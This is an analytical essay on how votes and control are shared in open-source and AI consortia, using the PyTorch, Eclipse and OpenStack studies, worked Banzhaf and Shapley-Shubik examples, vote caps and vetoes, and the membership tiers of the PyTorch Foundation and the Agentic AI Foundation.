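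The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* reports the foundation's view that bringing projects together under it "provides enough confidence for other organisations and big tech to start investing." The study bears this out for chip makers but not for anyone else. (Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, though a finding of almost no net gain is hardly an advertisement for its services.)

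Meta's own behavior fits the case for contribution-based control better, because Meta contributed less to PyTorch after it lost sole control. But Yue and Nagle do not claim that the loss of control caused the decline. Meta may have given PyTorch away because it already planned to spend less on it. Meta also kept much of the practical control. As late as July 2024, only its employees could complete the last step of adding a change to the code.

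### Eclipse and OpenStack

Eclipse, a set of tools for writing software, went through a similar change two decades earlier. IBM created it, paid for all of it and released it as open source in 2001. *From proprietary to collective governance* (O'Mahony and Karp, 2022) traced how outside companies behaved under four successive forms of governance. An earlier version of the research, *Competing on a Common Platform*, also focused on the participating companies' decisions rather than IBM's point of view.

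Outside companies participated more actively in Eclipse as IBM opened up access, but their participation fell when it became unclear who was leading the project. They began to lead parts of it only after it had a clear process for making decisions collectively. The study follows a single project, so it can't show how often companies hold back like this elsewhere. Its evidence counts equally against leaving one company in charge and against removing that company without setting up another way to make decisions.

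Eclipse still rewarded contributors. In *Mike Milinkovich's talk at OSS 2015 on "How the Eclipse Community Works"*, Riehle records that Milinkovich, who ran the Eclipse Foundation, recommended "pay to play" as a winning strategy, meaning that a company should pay its fee, commit staff and lead a project. This gives the company authority over the project it works on, which is easier to defend than authority over everything the foundation does.

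OpenStack's foundation limits how many directors may come from one company, but that limit does not cover who writes the code in each project. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) used OpenStack's development history to measure how far single companies dominated each code repository. Over 73% of repositories had a dominant company, and in each version about a quarter of the companies dominated at least one repository. Projects dominated by one company were less likely to survive.

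Projects that one company dominated more heavily also tended to have fewer companies and volunteers. Zhang, He and Zhou asked OpenStack developers about this, and 18 of the 34 who replied thought that domination went along with fewer companies taking part. One said that minor participants worried about being "free labor to the main sponsor of the project." The number of companies contributing to OpenStack fell from 222 in its 14th version to 86 in its 24th, although Zhang, He and Zhou say the decline also had technical causes.

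Domination may not have killed these projects. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* identifies five patterns, and the name of one, "Last remaining", suggests that some companies dominated a project only because everyone else had already left. Support from an organization can also help a project survive. *Quantifying Competitive Relationships Among Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,127 projects in which more than half became inactive within four years, but those backed by organizations or larger communities lasted longer. Relying on a single company could still be dangerous.

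The most common reason companies gave for leaving OpenStack was that they had either achieved their own goals or failed to achieve them, according to *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack*. More votes would not have kept a company whose cloud business had collapsed. Qin and colleagues note that some companies left because their plans and the project's had diverged, and more control might have persuaded those companies to stay.

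These findings may not carry over to frontier AI, because Meta and IBM gave up control voluntarily and chose when to do it. Studies of this kind leave out companies that would have left rather than share control, since those companies had no reason to offer. A consortium that forced an unwilling member to give up control might lose far more of that member's work than PyTorch lost of Meta's.

A company also gives up unusually little by sharing software. Meta could give PyTorch away and keep using it in its own products, whereas a chip that is training a consortium's model cannot train Meta's at the same time. A company that shared a frontier model's weights might also be giving its competitors the product it sells. Large contributors to a joint AI model may therefore insist on much more control than Meta did.

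These studies count commits, companies and surviving projects, but those counts don't show whether anyone made better decisions. A safety consortium could double its number of contributors and still adopt a test that misses most dangerous models.

### Careful decisions, but for whom?

The claim that members with the most at stake decide most carefully is plausible. A member with one vote in 60 and not much to gain has little reason to read a long technical draft. Larkspur has people whose job is to read it. Meta had an even better reason to be careful with PyTorch, because it ran the latest version of the code in its own products.

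Economists make a related point more precisely. As Yue and Nagle explain it, people invest less in a joint project if somebody else can later decide how to use the result, so control should go to whoever's investment would add the most value overall. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving contributors control, but it depends on how much more a member would invest if it had control. Past contributions may be a poor guide to that. Big Atlantis pays for everything and would do so without any added incentive. At PyTorch, Meta had done most of the work, but the chip makers responded more strongly to the change in control.

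The comparison with shareholders also fails in a safety body. Every share in a company gains or loses by the same amount, so the largest shareholder usually has the most to gain from a decision that is good for all of them. But suppose the consortium is deciding how many attempts a model gets to break into a simulated network. A lenient rule helps Larkspur release its next model on time, while the owners of real networks bear much of the risk. Larkspur will think carefully about the decision, but mainly about its own interests. The network owners also have a great deal at stake, and they may have contributed nothing.

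Large contributors can fairly ask for a say in how their money is spent and for protection against a competitor that could make their work worthless. Engineers who know a piece of code well should also have more influence over it than people who don't. None of this requires a consortium to distribute all its votes by contribution, and a consortium that tried would first have to decide what counts as a contribution. Meta made 71% of PyTorch's commits but opened only 53% of its issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes. People with no known company affiliation made 11% of the commits and opened 32% of the issues. Finding a serious bug can be worth more than writing a hundred lines of code. Putting a dollar value on a week's access to an unreleased model would be harder still, and whoever set that value would have a large say in who controlled the consortium.

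Even if everyone agreed on how to measure contributions, proportional votes would not necessarily produce proportional control. With 71% of the votes, Meta would win every decision that needs a simple majority, even though other contributors supplied 29% of the work.

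## Why a share of the votes is not the same as voting power

A member with less than half the votes can't pass anything alone, but it may still decide most outcomes. A smaller member's votes may never make a difference.

Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, and each member casts all of its votes the same way. A proposal passes if the votes in favor reach the quota. A member's voting weight is its share of the votes, and its voting power is how often its vote changes the outcome. The two can differ widely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) gives an example in which four members hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, so a majority is 15. Any two of the three larger members can reach 15, so those three have equal power. The fourth member has no power because its 2 votes can never turn a defeat into a win. Luxembourg also had votes but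 no power in the Council of the European Union between 1958 and 1972, according to Petróczy's *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025).

### Counting swings

Suppose a consortium has five members, A to E, with 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 votes, and a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes. The Banzhaf index measures their power in three steps:

1. List every combination of members whose votes reach the quota. Each one is a winning coalition, even if its members never spoke to one another.
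2. In each winning coalition, find the members whose departure would bring the total below the quota. Each of them gets one swing.
3. Add up each member's swings and divide by the total for all members.

| Winning coalitions | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| AB, ABE | 70, 75 | A, B |
| AC, ACE | 60, 65 | A, C |
| AD, ADE | 55, 60 | A, D |
| ABC, ABD, ACD, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | 70 to 95 | A |
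| BCDE | 55 | B, C, D, E |
| ABCDE | 100 | None |

A has 13 swings, B, C and D have 3 each, and E has 1, for a total of 23. So A has 13/23 of the power, or about 57%, with 45% of the votes. B has two and a half times as many votes as D but the same power (13%), because A needs only 6 more votes to win and B, C and D can each supply them. E is one vote short.

The 57% is A's share of all swings. A's vote changes the outcome in 13 of the 16 ways the other four members could split between yes and no, so if all splits are equally likely, A has a 13/16, or 81%, probability of being decisive. Under the same assumption, a member with *s* swings in a consortium of *n* members has a probability of *s*/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being decisive.

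Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, developed this way of measuring power in 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, explain that he started from a voter's chance of being on the winning side. A voter with no influence still wins half the time if everyone else votes at random, so Penrose counted only the excess over one half, which equals half the probability of being decisive. With random voting, A would be on the winning side about 91% of the time and E about 53%.

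Few people noticed Penrose's paper. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented its main idea and used it to show that weighted voting on the Nassau County Board of Supervisors was unfair, as Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes. His followers later turned the count of swings into shares that add up to 100%.

### A second index

Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), published between Penrose's work and Banzhaf's, introduced the Shapley-Shubik index. The index assumes that members declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Five members can declare their support in 120 different orders. A is pivotal in 66 of them (55%), B, C and D are pivotal in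 16 each (13%), and E is pivotal in 6 (5%). E is pivotal only when B, C and D all come before it and A comes last.

Both indices count the same swings. The Banzhaf index gives them all equal weight, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives a swing by a member who joins *t* others a weight of *t*!(*n* − *t* − 1)!/*n*!, where *n* is the total number of members. This weight is largest when the member joins very few of the others or nearly all of them.

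This hardly matters with five members but can matter a great deal in a big consortium. Petróczy considers one member with 20% of the votes and 200 small members who share the rest equally. At a 50% quota, the large member has 98% of the power under the Banzhaf index but 25% under the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf figure is so high because 200 members who vote independently tend to split almost evenly. The large member loses only if about 125 of them vote against it, which happens by chance less than once in a thousand votes.

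Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, tested the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices on 444 large British companies. He had no direct record of who controlled each company, so he relied on earlier case studies and expert opinion, which suggested that a shareholder with 20% to 30% often has working control. Whether such a shareholder has control depends on the other shareholders. At two of the companies, Sun Life and Liberty, the largest shareholder held about 22%. The second-largest held only 3.5% at Sun Life, but almost 23% at Liberty. Under the Banzhaf index, the largest shareholder had at least 98% of the power at Sun Life and between 20% and 23% at Liberty. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, it had 28% at Sun Life and 25% at Liberty, a much smaller difference than a rival of nearly equal size ought to make. Leech concluded that the Banzhaf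 index was the better measure of shareholders' power.

There is also a theoretical reason for most consortia to prefer the Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley-Shubik index measures power as a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, while the Banzhaf index measures it as influence over whether a proposal passes. Influence matters more when a consortium votes on a safety test, because the test applies to every developer however it voted. The Shapley-Shubik index might suit a vote on how to divide a research budget.

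Anyone who quotes a power index should name it, because critics and supporters of a voting rule can each choose the index that suits their case. For the UN Security Council, *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) reports that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member under the Shapley-Shubik index, but only about 10 times under the Banzhaf index.

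### What a cap changes

If the five-member consortium caps each member at 25 votes and does not redistribute A's lost votes, the total falls to 80 and a majority is 41.

| Winning coalitions | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| AB, ABC, ABD, ABE, ABDE | 50 to 65 | A, B |
| ACD | 50 | A, C, D |
| ACE | 45 | A, C, E |
| ACDE | 55 | A, C |
| BCD | 50 | B, C, D |
| BCE | 45 | B, C, E |
| BCDE | 55 | B, C |
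| ABCD, ABCE, ABCDE | 70 to 80 | None |

The swings are now 8, 8, 6, 2 and 2, which makes 26.

| Member | Votes before | Power before | Votes after | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 57% | 25 | 31% |
| B | 25 | 13% | 25 | 31% |
| C | 15 | 13% | 15 | 23% |
| D | 10 | 13% | 10 | 8% |
| E | 5 | 4% | 5 | 8% |

The cap cuts A's share of the power by almost half, which is presumably what its designers wanted. But much of that power goes to B, the second-largest member. D ends up weaker, even though its 10 votes are now a larger share of the total. Before the cap, A could win with D's help alone, so D was as useful to A as B was. After the cap, B is the only member that can give A a majority by itself.

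A and B could pass any proposal together before the cap, and they still can. C, D and E have 30 votes between them, so they can neither pass a proposal on their own nor stop one that A and B both support. If A and B are both AI developers and the others are universities, the cap has reduced the risk that A takes control alone, but not the risk that A and B take control together.

### Supermajorities and the veto

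A consortium could instead keep the same votes and raise the quota. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the original 100 votes, or 67, A can no longer win with only C or D and needs either B or both C and D. But the other four members have only 55 votes, so nothing can pass without A.

A member has a veto when the other members together have too few votes to meet the quota. If *w* is the member's share of the votes and *q* is the quota as a share of the total, the member has a veto when 1 − *w* < *q*, or equivalently *w* > 1 − *q*. With a two-thirds quota, any member with more than a third of the votes has a veto. With an 85% quota, which the International Monetary Fund uses for some important decisions, any member with more than 15% has one.

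The Banzhaf index can be misleading here. With the two-thirds quota, the swings are 10, 6, 2, 2 and 0, so A's share of the power falls from 57% to 50% even though it gains a veto. E's five votes can no longer change any outcome. Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing such shares between two voting rules, because the total number of swings changes too. They also point out that two measures James Coleman proposed in 1971 contain important additional information. The power to prevent action is how often a member could change its vote and defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, and the power to initiate action is how often it could rescue one that would otherwise fail.

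| Rule | A's power to prevent | A's power to initiate | Splits in which a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no cap | 13/15 (87%) | 13/17 (76%) | 15/32 (47%) |
| Majority, 25-vote cap | 8/14 (57%) | 8/18 (44%) | 14/32 (44%) |
| Two-thirds, no cap | 10/10 (100%) | 10/22 (45%) | 10/32 (31%) |

The two-thirds quota weakens A's power to get its own proposals passed about as much as the cap does, but it gives A complete power to prevent action. As Leech points out about the United States' veto in the IMF, a veto is not the same as control, which also requires getting your own proposals passed.

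How much a veto matters depends on what happens when a vote fails. If developers may release their models unless the consortium votes to stop them, a veto would let Larkspur release whatever it likes. If each release needs the consortium's approval, Larkspur couldn't use its veto to get its own models approved, but it could block its competitors' models. A high quota therefore protects whatever the default is, so a safety body should choose the default before the quota.

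A cap can remove the veto, but it has to be lower than one might expect. Let *c* be A's votes under the cap and *R* the votes of everyone else. The others can pass a proposal without A if *R* ≥ *q*(*R* + *c*). Solving for *c* gives:

*c* ≤ *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With a two-thirds quota, the other members can pass a motion without A only if A has at most half as many votes as they have combined. They have 55, so A's cap must be 27 or lower. Capping each member at a third of the original 100 votes would not be enough, because A would have 33 of the remaining 88 votes, or 37.5%. The quota would be 59, four more votes than the others have. The charter should therefore define the cap as a share of the votes that remain after capping, or give the removed votes to the other members so that the total stays at 100.

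For a three-quarters quota, the cap has to fall to 15, which also takes 10 votes from B. Even when no member has a veto alone, two members may still be able to block together. With a 25-vote cap and a two-thirds quota, A and E can block any proposal, because the other three members have 50 votes and need 54. To prevent every pair from blocking under a two-thirds quota, no two members could hold more than a third of the votes between them. That is impossible in a consortium of five, where the average pair holds 40%.

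Small changes to the quota may be easier to agree on than a cap. Petróczy notes that votes are usually tied to contributions or past agreements, while the quota is not. For the IMF's Board of Governors, she found that a quota of 58% or 59% would bring members' voting power closest to their share of the votes.

### Double majorities and square roots

A double majority requires a proposal to win under two ways of counting, or in two separate groups. In the five-member consortium, the rule could require 51 of the 100 votes and the support of three of the five members. A then needs any two allies instead of one. The swings become 10 for A and 4 for each of the others, so A has 38% of the power and the rest have 15% each. E's support now counts as much as B's. A has no veto, because the other four can outvote it, and its power to initiate action falls to 50%. The Council of the European Union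 has a more complicated rule, which *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) describes as a combination of three weighted votes.

This rule ties votes to contributions, which a large contributor might insist on, but prevents that contributor from winning with one small ally. Its weakness is that it counts members, so anyone who can bring in more members gains an advantage.

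A consortium that worries about collective capture could require each proposal to win a majority of developers and, separately, a majority of all other members. That would have stopped the five developers who outvoted 25 universities and consumer groups to keep failed test results secret. But each group could also block any proposal from the other, so the developers could stop the consortium from adopting a new test.

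Penrose suggested another system for a world assembly, in which each country's power would be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. A country with 100 times as many voters would have 10 times the power. If *n* people in a country vote independently and at random, each person's chance of deciding the national result is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. Giving the country's delegate power proportional to √*n* would cancel this out, so voters in every country would have equal influence on the assembly.

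Gelman and colleagues found that the assumption behind this rule fails in practice. If it were right, winning margins in US presidential elections would shrink as states got larger, in proportion to the number of voters to the power of −0.5. In state results from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was only −0.16, because voters swing together in response to events like recessions and scandals. When they removed the national swings and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, the exponent became −0.494, very close to the −0.5 that Penrose's assumption predicts. They conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair.

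The case for square roots is weaker still when votes depend on money, because the votes then don't represent people. A consortium might still adopt square roots as a compromise between equal and proportional votes. Taking the square root of each member's votes in the example would give A 32% of the votes and 38% of the power. But A could then double its votes by splitting into four subsidiaries that each paid a quarter of its contribution, unless the consortium counted them as one member.

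### The case against power indices

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis object that the indices ignore what members want, or incorporate it in ways that give unstable results. They also argue that no index can account for who controls the agenda. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), they criticize the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely.

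The capped consortium, in which A and B each have 31% of the power, illustrates the objection about preferences. If A and B always vote together, they have all the power. If they always vote against each other, nothing can pass without C, because whichever of them is in favor has 25 votes, and D and E can raise that only to 40 of the 80. C would then have a veto with 15 votes, even though the voting rule had not changed.

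Bargaining can change the result too. A could support B's proposal this month in return for B's vote next month, even if they disagree about both proposals. The large member with 98% of the power would be much weaker if the 200 small members talked to one another, because 130 of them could block a proposal by agreeing to oppose it.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that the indices leave preferences out on purpose. The indices measure the voting rule itself as an "empty shell", before anyone knows who will want what. Preferences and alliances change, so it would be a mistake to design a constitution around the current ones. Researchers who want to study actual power can add information about preferences and use the power that the rule alone gives as a benchmark.

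This is a good reply when nobody can predict the disputes, which may be the case in a consortium that maintains a shared protocol. It is less convincing for a safety body in which developers vote on tests of their own models, because they will probably still share an interest in lenient tests a year later. Gelman and colleagues accept judging a voting rule without reference to particular votes, but argue that the assumptions used to judge it should still match how people vote on average.

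A consortium can partly address this problem by calculating the index twice, first with every member separate and then with members who share a lasting interest combined into one. Researchers call such standing alliances a priori unions and have developed indices for them. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applies one such index to the IMF.

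Agenda control is harder to include in a measure of voting power. Suppose A's engineers write the only draft of a safety test, and the other members prefer it to having no test. The draft passes unanimously, although B, C, D and E would all have chosen a stricter version if offered one. A's measured voting power would be the same if a university had written the draft.

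## What different membership fees buy

The PyTorch Foundation, which has looked after Meta's AI software since 2022, gives each member of its governing board one vote, regardless of how much their company contributes. A company's fee determines whether it gets a seat on the board and whether it can choose the person who sits there. The Agentic AI Foundation works in a similar way, with different numbers. One company's votes are therefore easy to count, but working out what the highest-paying companies can do together takes more arithmetic.

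### Seats at the PyTorch Foundation

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* includes the version of the PyTorch Foundation's charter that took effect on January 1, 2026. The charter lists four membership tiers.

| Tier | Annual fee | Seats on the governing board | Who picks the representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with a two-year commitment | One per member | Each member picks its own |
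| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | One for every ten members, up to three | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Associate (approved non-profits) | None | One at most, if the board agrees | The board, from the members' nominees |

Fractions don't count, but Gold and Silver each get at least one seat if they have any members. Every member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a company at least another $5,000 a year.

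The remaining board seat goes to the chair of the Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates the foundation's software projects. Each Platinum member has a vote on this council, and so does each project the foundation has admitted to it. There is one vote for every three Gold members, and Silver members get none.

Gold members elect their own representatives to the technical council, but they can only nominate candidates for the governing board, which controls the money. The board decides each year which nominees to accept. There may be an innocent reason for this, such as wanting a mix of skills. But Gold representatives probably know that if they keep voting against the Platinum members, the board could replace them with more agreeable nominees.

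The charter bars the board from technical management. The board approves the budget, elects the officers and protects the brand, but it can't change PyTorch's license or the rules for becoming a maintainer. Companies pay for seats on the board, so the ban keeps those paid seats separate from decisions about the code. The one major exception is that the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if at least four-fifths of its members agree. It can also affect technical work indirectly by deciding which projects get money.

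Most decisions at a board meeting need a simple majority, as long as more than half of the voting power is present. Amending the charter requires two-thirds of the entire board and the Linux Foundation's approval.

### A board of seventeen

Suppose the foundation has 12 Platinum, 6 Gold and 25 Silver members, and the board has chosen not to seat an Associate. Platinum members have 12 board seats, Gold members have two and Silver members have two. The chair of the technical council brings the total to 17.

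| Decision | Votes needed | Can the 12 Platinum members do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a budget, with everyone present | 9 | Yes, with three votes to spare |
| Choose the Gold and Silver representatives | 9 | Yes, with three votes to spare |
| Amend the charter | 12 | Yes, if the Linux Foundation approves |
| Remove the lead maintainer | 14 | No, they are two votes short |

The other five board members can't pass anything without the votes of four Platinum members. They can block a charter amendment only if at least one Platinum member joins them.

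The charter is ambiguous about whether the council's chair can vote. One clause gives a vote to every representative on the board, but another mentions only the Platinum, Gold and Silver representatives. With 16 votes instead of 17, the Platinum members could still amend the charter but would be one vote short of removing the lead maintainer.

The four-fifths rule protects the lead maintainer less than it seems to, because the Platinum members have some influence over who fills the other five seats. On the technical council, they have 12 votes, Gold members have two, and each project has one. If the council includes fewer than ten projects, the Platinum members can elect its chair, who would be their 13th vote on the board. They can also choose among the nominees for the four Gold and Silver seats, and with the chair's vote they need only one of those four to agree with them.

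The Platinum members could remove the lead maintainer even more simply by first changing the four-fifths rule. The rule is part of the charter, which 12 votes can amend, so they could lower the threshold to a simple majority and then hold the removal vote. This would need the Linux Foundation's approval, so the lead maintainer's protection depends on the Linux Foundation's willingness to refuse.

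All of this depends on 12 companies agreeing, which is far from certain. Some of PyTorch's contributors make competing chips, and a company that relied on the lead maintainer to support its chip would have good reason to vote no. A single Platinum member could stop an amendment if the five other board members also opposed it.

Growth in the Gold tier would weaken the Platinum members further. If there were 12 Gold members instead of 6, Gold would have four seats on a board of 19. An amendment would then need 13 votes, one more than the Platinum members have. Growth in the Silver tier would have much less effect, because Silver members get three seats whether there are 30 of them or 300.

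The charter doesn't tie votes directly to money, but seats can still end up roughly in proportion to fees. If every Silver member in the example has between 100 and 499 employees, each pays $25,000, and the foundation collects about $5.7 million a year. The Platinum members pay 73% of this and hold 71% of the seats. The main difference from contribution-based voting is that no company has more than one of the 17 seats, or about 6%.

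Gold members get the worst deal in this example. Three of them together pay $450,000 for one seat, $100,000 more than a Platinum member pays, and they don't get the final say over who fills it.

### Eight places at the Agentic AI Foundation

Platinum membership, the top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation, costs $350,000 a year and comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Eight companies took all eight places at the launch in December 2025, and the foundation lists the tier as unavailable, so other companies can't join it.

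Everyone else has to choose among the lower tiers. Gold membership costs $200,000, and Silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. Companies that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associates, but they can't vote or sit on the board.

Gold members share one elected board seat, for which they can nominate candidates. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that Zhong Wu of Shopify took the seat in January 2026. David Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services.

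The foundation started with 18 Gold members and announced another 18 in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), four in May, three in August and seven in October, which brings the total to 50 if nobody has left. At list prices, the 50 Gold members together pay $10 million a year and share one seat, while the eight Platinum members together pay $2.8 million and have eight seats. Under the PyTorch Foundation's formula, 50 Gold members would have 16 seats, twice as many as the Platinum members.

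Board seats at the Agentic AI Foundation depend mostly on which companies were there at the start, not on fees. This is easiest to defend for Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which donated the three original projects. The other five founders may have earned their seats in ways other than paying fees, such as lending engineers. But a company that joins now can't get a Platinum seat unless one opens up, even if it does more than any of them.

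In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed Wu and representatives of seven Platinum members, but nobody from Block, which was also entitled to a seat. If all nine seats were filled, each seat carried one vote, and decisions needed a simple majority, Wu's vote would decide the result only when the Platinum members split four to four. This would happen about 27% of the time if the Platinum members voted independently and at random, and never if they all voted the same way.

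### Who admits projects and who leads discussions

The Agentic AI Foundation ties technical decisions even more closely to membership. Nalley reported in February that its board had appointed one representative of each Platinum member to the technical committee, which decides which projects to admit. The committee still had the same makeup in July, when the foundation listed eight committee members, with Anthropic's representative as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. Gold members and the projects themselves had no seats, whereas the PyTorch Foundation's council includes both.

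Admission by the committee gives a project staff support and the backing of the largest companies in the field, though the committee does not run the projects it admits. MCP, for example, has its own maintainers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, and then the governing board's approval. The committee has eight members, so a project needs five votes. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so four companies can keep a project out by not voting.

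The committee has not reserved admission for its own members' projects. Of the four projects that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October, two came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the others came from Hugging Face and Alibaba, which are not Platinum members. Applicants don't even have to belong to the foundation. This is decent evidence that the committee is open to outsiders. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the projects that the committee turned down, since it could accept most outsiders and still exclude the few that threaten its members' products. That comparison is possible because applications are public, the committee explains its rejections, and anyone may watch its meetings.

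Other foundations also give their top tier a direct say in technical matters. At LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation body, each Premier member (the equivalent of Platinum) appoints a voting representative to the technical council, according to *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)*.

The Agentic AI Foundation's working groups are more open than its committee. They draft proposals on subjects such as security, payments by agents, and how an agent proves its identity. In February there were seven groups, and all members could take part. Nalley is inconsistent about who led them, writing first that a Platinum member chaired each group and later that the chairs came from both Platinum and Gold members.

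In April, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page did not list chairing a working group as a benefit of Gold or Silver membership. But by June, *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026) was encouraging members to chair groups and propose new ones. Under the October list of benefits, Gold and Silver members are eligible to chair groups, and even Associates may propose them.

Pineda wants members to be "holding the pen", and a chair can shape a proposal long before anyone votes on it. But the group must send its proposal to the governing board and the technical committee. The foundation has therefore let more people lead discussions while keeping its limit of eight Platinum members. It also reserves the right to change or withdraw membership benefits at any time.

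### Looser links between fees and control

A foundation can sell seats on its board without giving the buyers seats on its technical committee. Nalley compares the Agentic AI Foundation's growth with that of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a Linux Foundation body for software that runs large applications in data centers. The CNCF has nearly 800 members, and those that pay the most appoint people to its governing board. But a separate Technical Oversight Committee decides which projects to admit, within the scope the board sets.

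The CNCF's board chooses six of the eleven people on that committee. Users of the software, project maintainers and the committee itself choose the other five. A company can therefore pay the highest fee for years without having anyone on the committee, and an engineer from a small company can win a seat. Fees still buy some influence, because a majority of the board can choose a majority of the committee. If the Agentic AI Foundation adopted this system, its Platinum members could fill six of the eleven seats with their own employees. They would probably find that harder to justify than they do now, when the seats come with membership.

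At the Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust, the top-paying companies appoint some directors and the people who run the Rust project choose others. Decisions need a double majority, meaning a majority of each group. If the PyTorch Foundation had such a rule and five project directors, its 12 Platinum members could not amend the charter unless at least three of those five agreed.

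The double majority gives the people who do the work a veto that no membership fee can buy. But it also lets three people block a budget that every company supports. The two groups are also not completely separate, because some project directors may work for companies that belong to the foundation. A double majority protects the project best when its directors don't depend on those companies for a living.

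The Apache Software Foundation goes further and admits only individuals as members. Existing members elect new ones and also elect the board. Companies can donate as sponsors, but sponsorship doesn't give them a vote. Members who change jobs keep their membership, whereas a Platinum representative who leaves their company normally gives up the seat to a colleague.

Companies can still gain influence under Apache's system by employing the people who have it. The system also depends on companies donating without getting a seat in return, which may be realistic for software they already use and pay their own engineers to improve. A body that tests frontier models needs far more money and computing power, and potential funders might not give these as freely. The chip makers that increased their work on PyTorch without a board seat are an encouraging example, but their code made their own products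 more useful.

### When individual members lost their vote

Members can also lose rights they already have. The Linux Foundation used to let individuals join for $99 a year and elect two of its directors. Companies appointed most of the others, and those that paid the highest fee had the most seats. In January 2016, the foundation changed its bylaws so that individual members could no longer elect anyone.

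Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, drew attention to the change in a blog post, *Linux Foundation quietly drops community representation*. He pointed out that it came a few months after Karen Sandler had announced she would run for one of the seats. Sandler headed the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that was paying for a lawsuit against VMware, a Linux Foundation member, over its alleged violation of Linux's license. It looked to critics as if the foundation had abolished an election to keep out a candidate its corporate members disliked.

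Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, replied that the board's structure had not changed, and that it kept the same directors and the same ratio of corporate to community directors. He said the board had wanted to recruit community directors the way other leading organizations in the industry do.

The timing gives the critics' suspicion some support, but it doesn't prove why the board acted. Zemlin's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because he answered the charge that the community had lost its seats, and the more serious loss was the community's right to choose who filled them. Two elected directors could not have outvoted the companies, but they could have asked awkward questions, and the board could not have replaced them with people it preferred.

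The PyTorch Foundation's Gold and Silver members are in a similar position, since they have seats on the board but don't control who fills them. The 2016 change also affects how much the Linux Foundation's approval protects them. Platinum members who want to amend the charter of one of its foundations need the Linux Foundation's consent, but its own board consists mostly of companies' representatives, and some companies can be in the top tier of both. The Linux Foundation has a reason to refuse an outrageous amendment, which would damage its reputation for neutrality, but it may not object to a modest one that favors its largest funders.

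### One company or a whole tier

Membership tiers are good at stopping a single company from buying extra votes. If the hypothetical developer Larkspur joined the PyTorch Foundation and offered ten times the Platinum fee, it would still have one seat. It also couldn't gain seats by signing up its subsidiaries, because the Linux Foundation counts a member and any company it owns more than 50% of as one member.

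This rule doesn't cover every tie between members. Two sister companies would apparently count as separate members if their parent company had not joined, and an investment below 50% makes no difference, however large. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All five are Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and a 50% rule would treat them as five independent companies. They may well act independently, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete fiercely with one another, but a calculation of their voting power should also allow for the possibility that they don't.

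A company might also try to gain influence through the cheapest tier. At the PyTorch Foundation, a firm with fewer than 50 employees pays $5,000 for Silver membership, plus $5,000 to belong to the Linux Foundation. A large company could therefore create a Silver seat by paying $100,000 to cover the fees of ten friendly startups, which is less than a third of the price of a Platinum seat. Two rules that weaken honest Silver members also make this tactic less effective. The board chooses the Silver representative, so the company could not be sure that one of the startups would get the seat, and Silver members can have at most three seats, which keeps the possible gain small.

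Tiers do much less to stop the highest-paying companies from acting together. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the Platinum members have eight of the nine board seats and, as of July, every seat on the technical committee. They have been able to act as a bloc, but that is not evidence that they have done so. Nalley's best example of cooperation between them is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, building partly on a community project, and it works in several companies' products. The companies benefited, as did everyone who would otherwise have had to write a separate version for each product.

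Cooperation among the Platinum members would be more worrying where their interests differ from everyone else's. Public-interest groups are badly placed to notice or object to it. Stanford University, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the US standards agency NIST have all joined the Agentic AI Foundation as Associates, so none of them can vote. The Gates Foundation is a Gold member, but it shares its one seat with banks, software companies and many other businesses.

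All eight Platinum members have an interest in keeping the board small, however much they compete elsewhere, because each has a larger say on a board of nine than it would on a board of 20. If they can decide whether Gold members get more seats, they are deciding whether to dilute their own votes.
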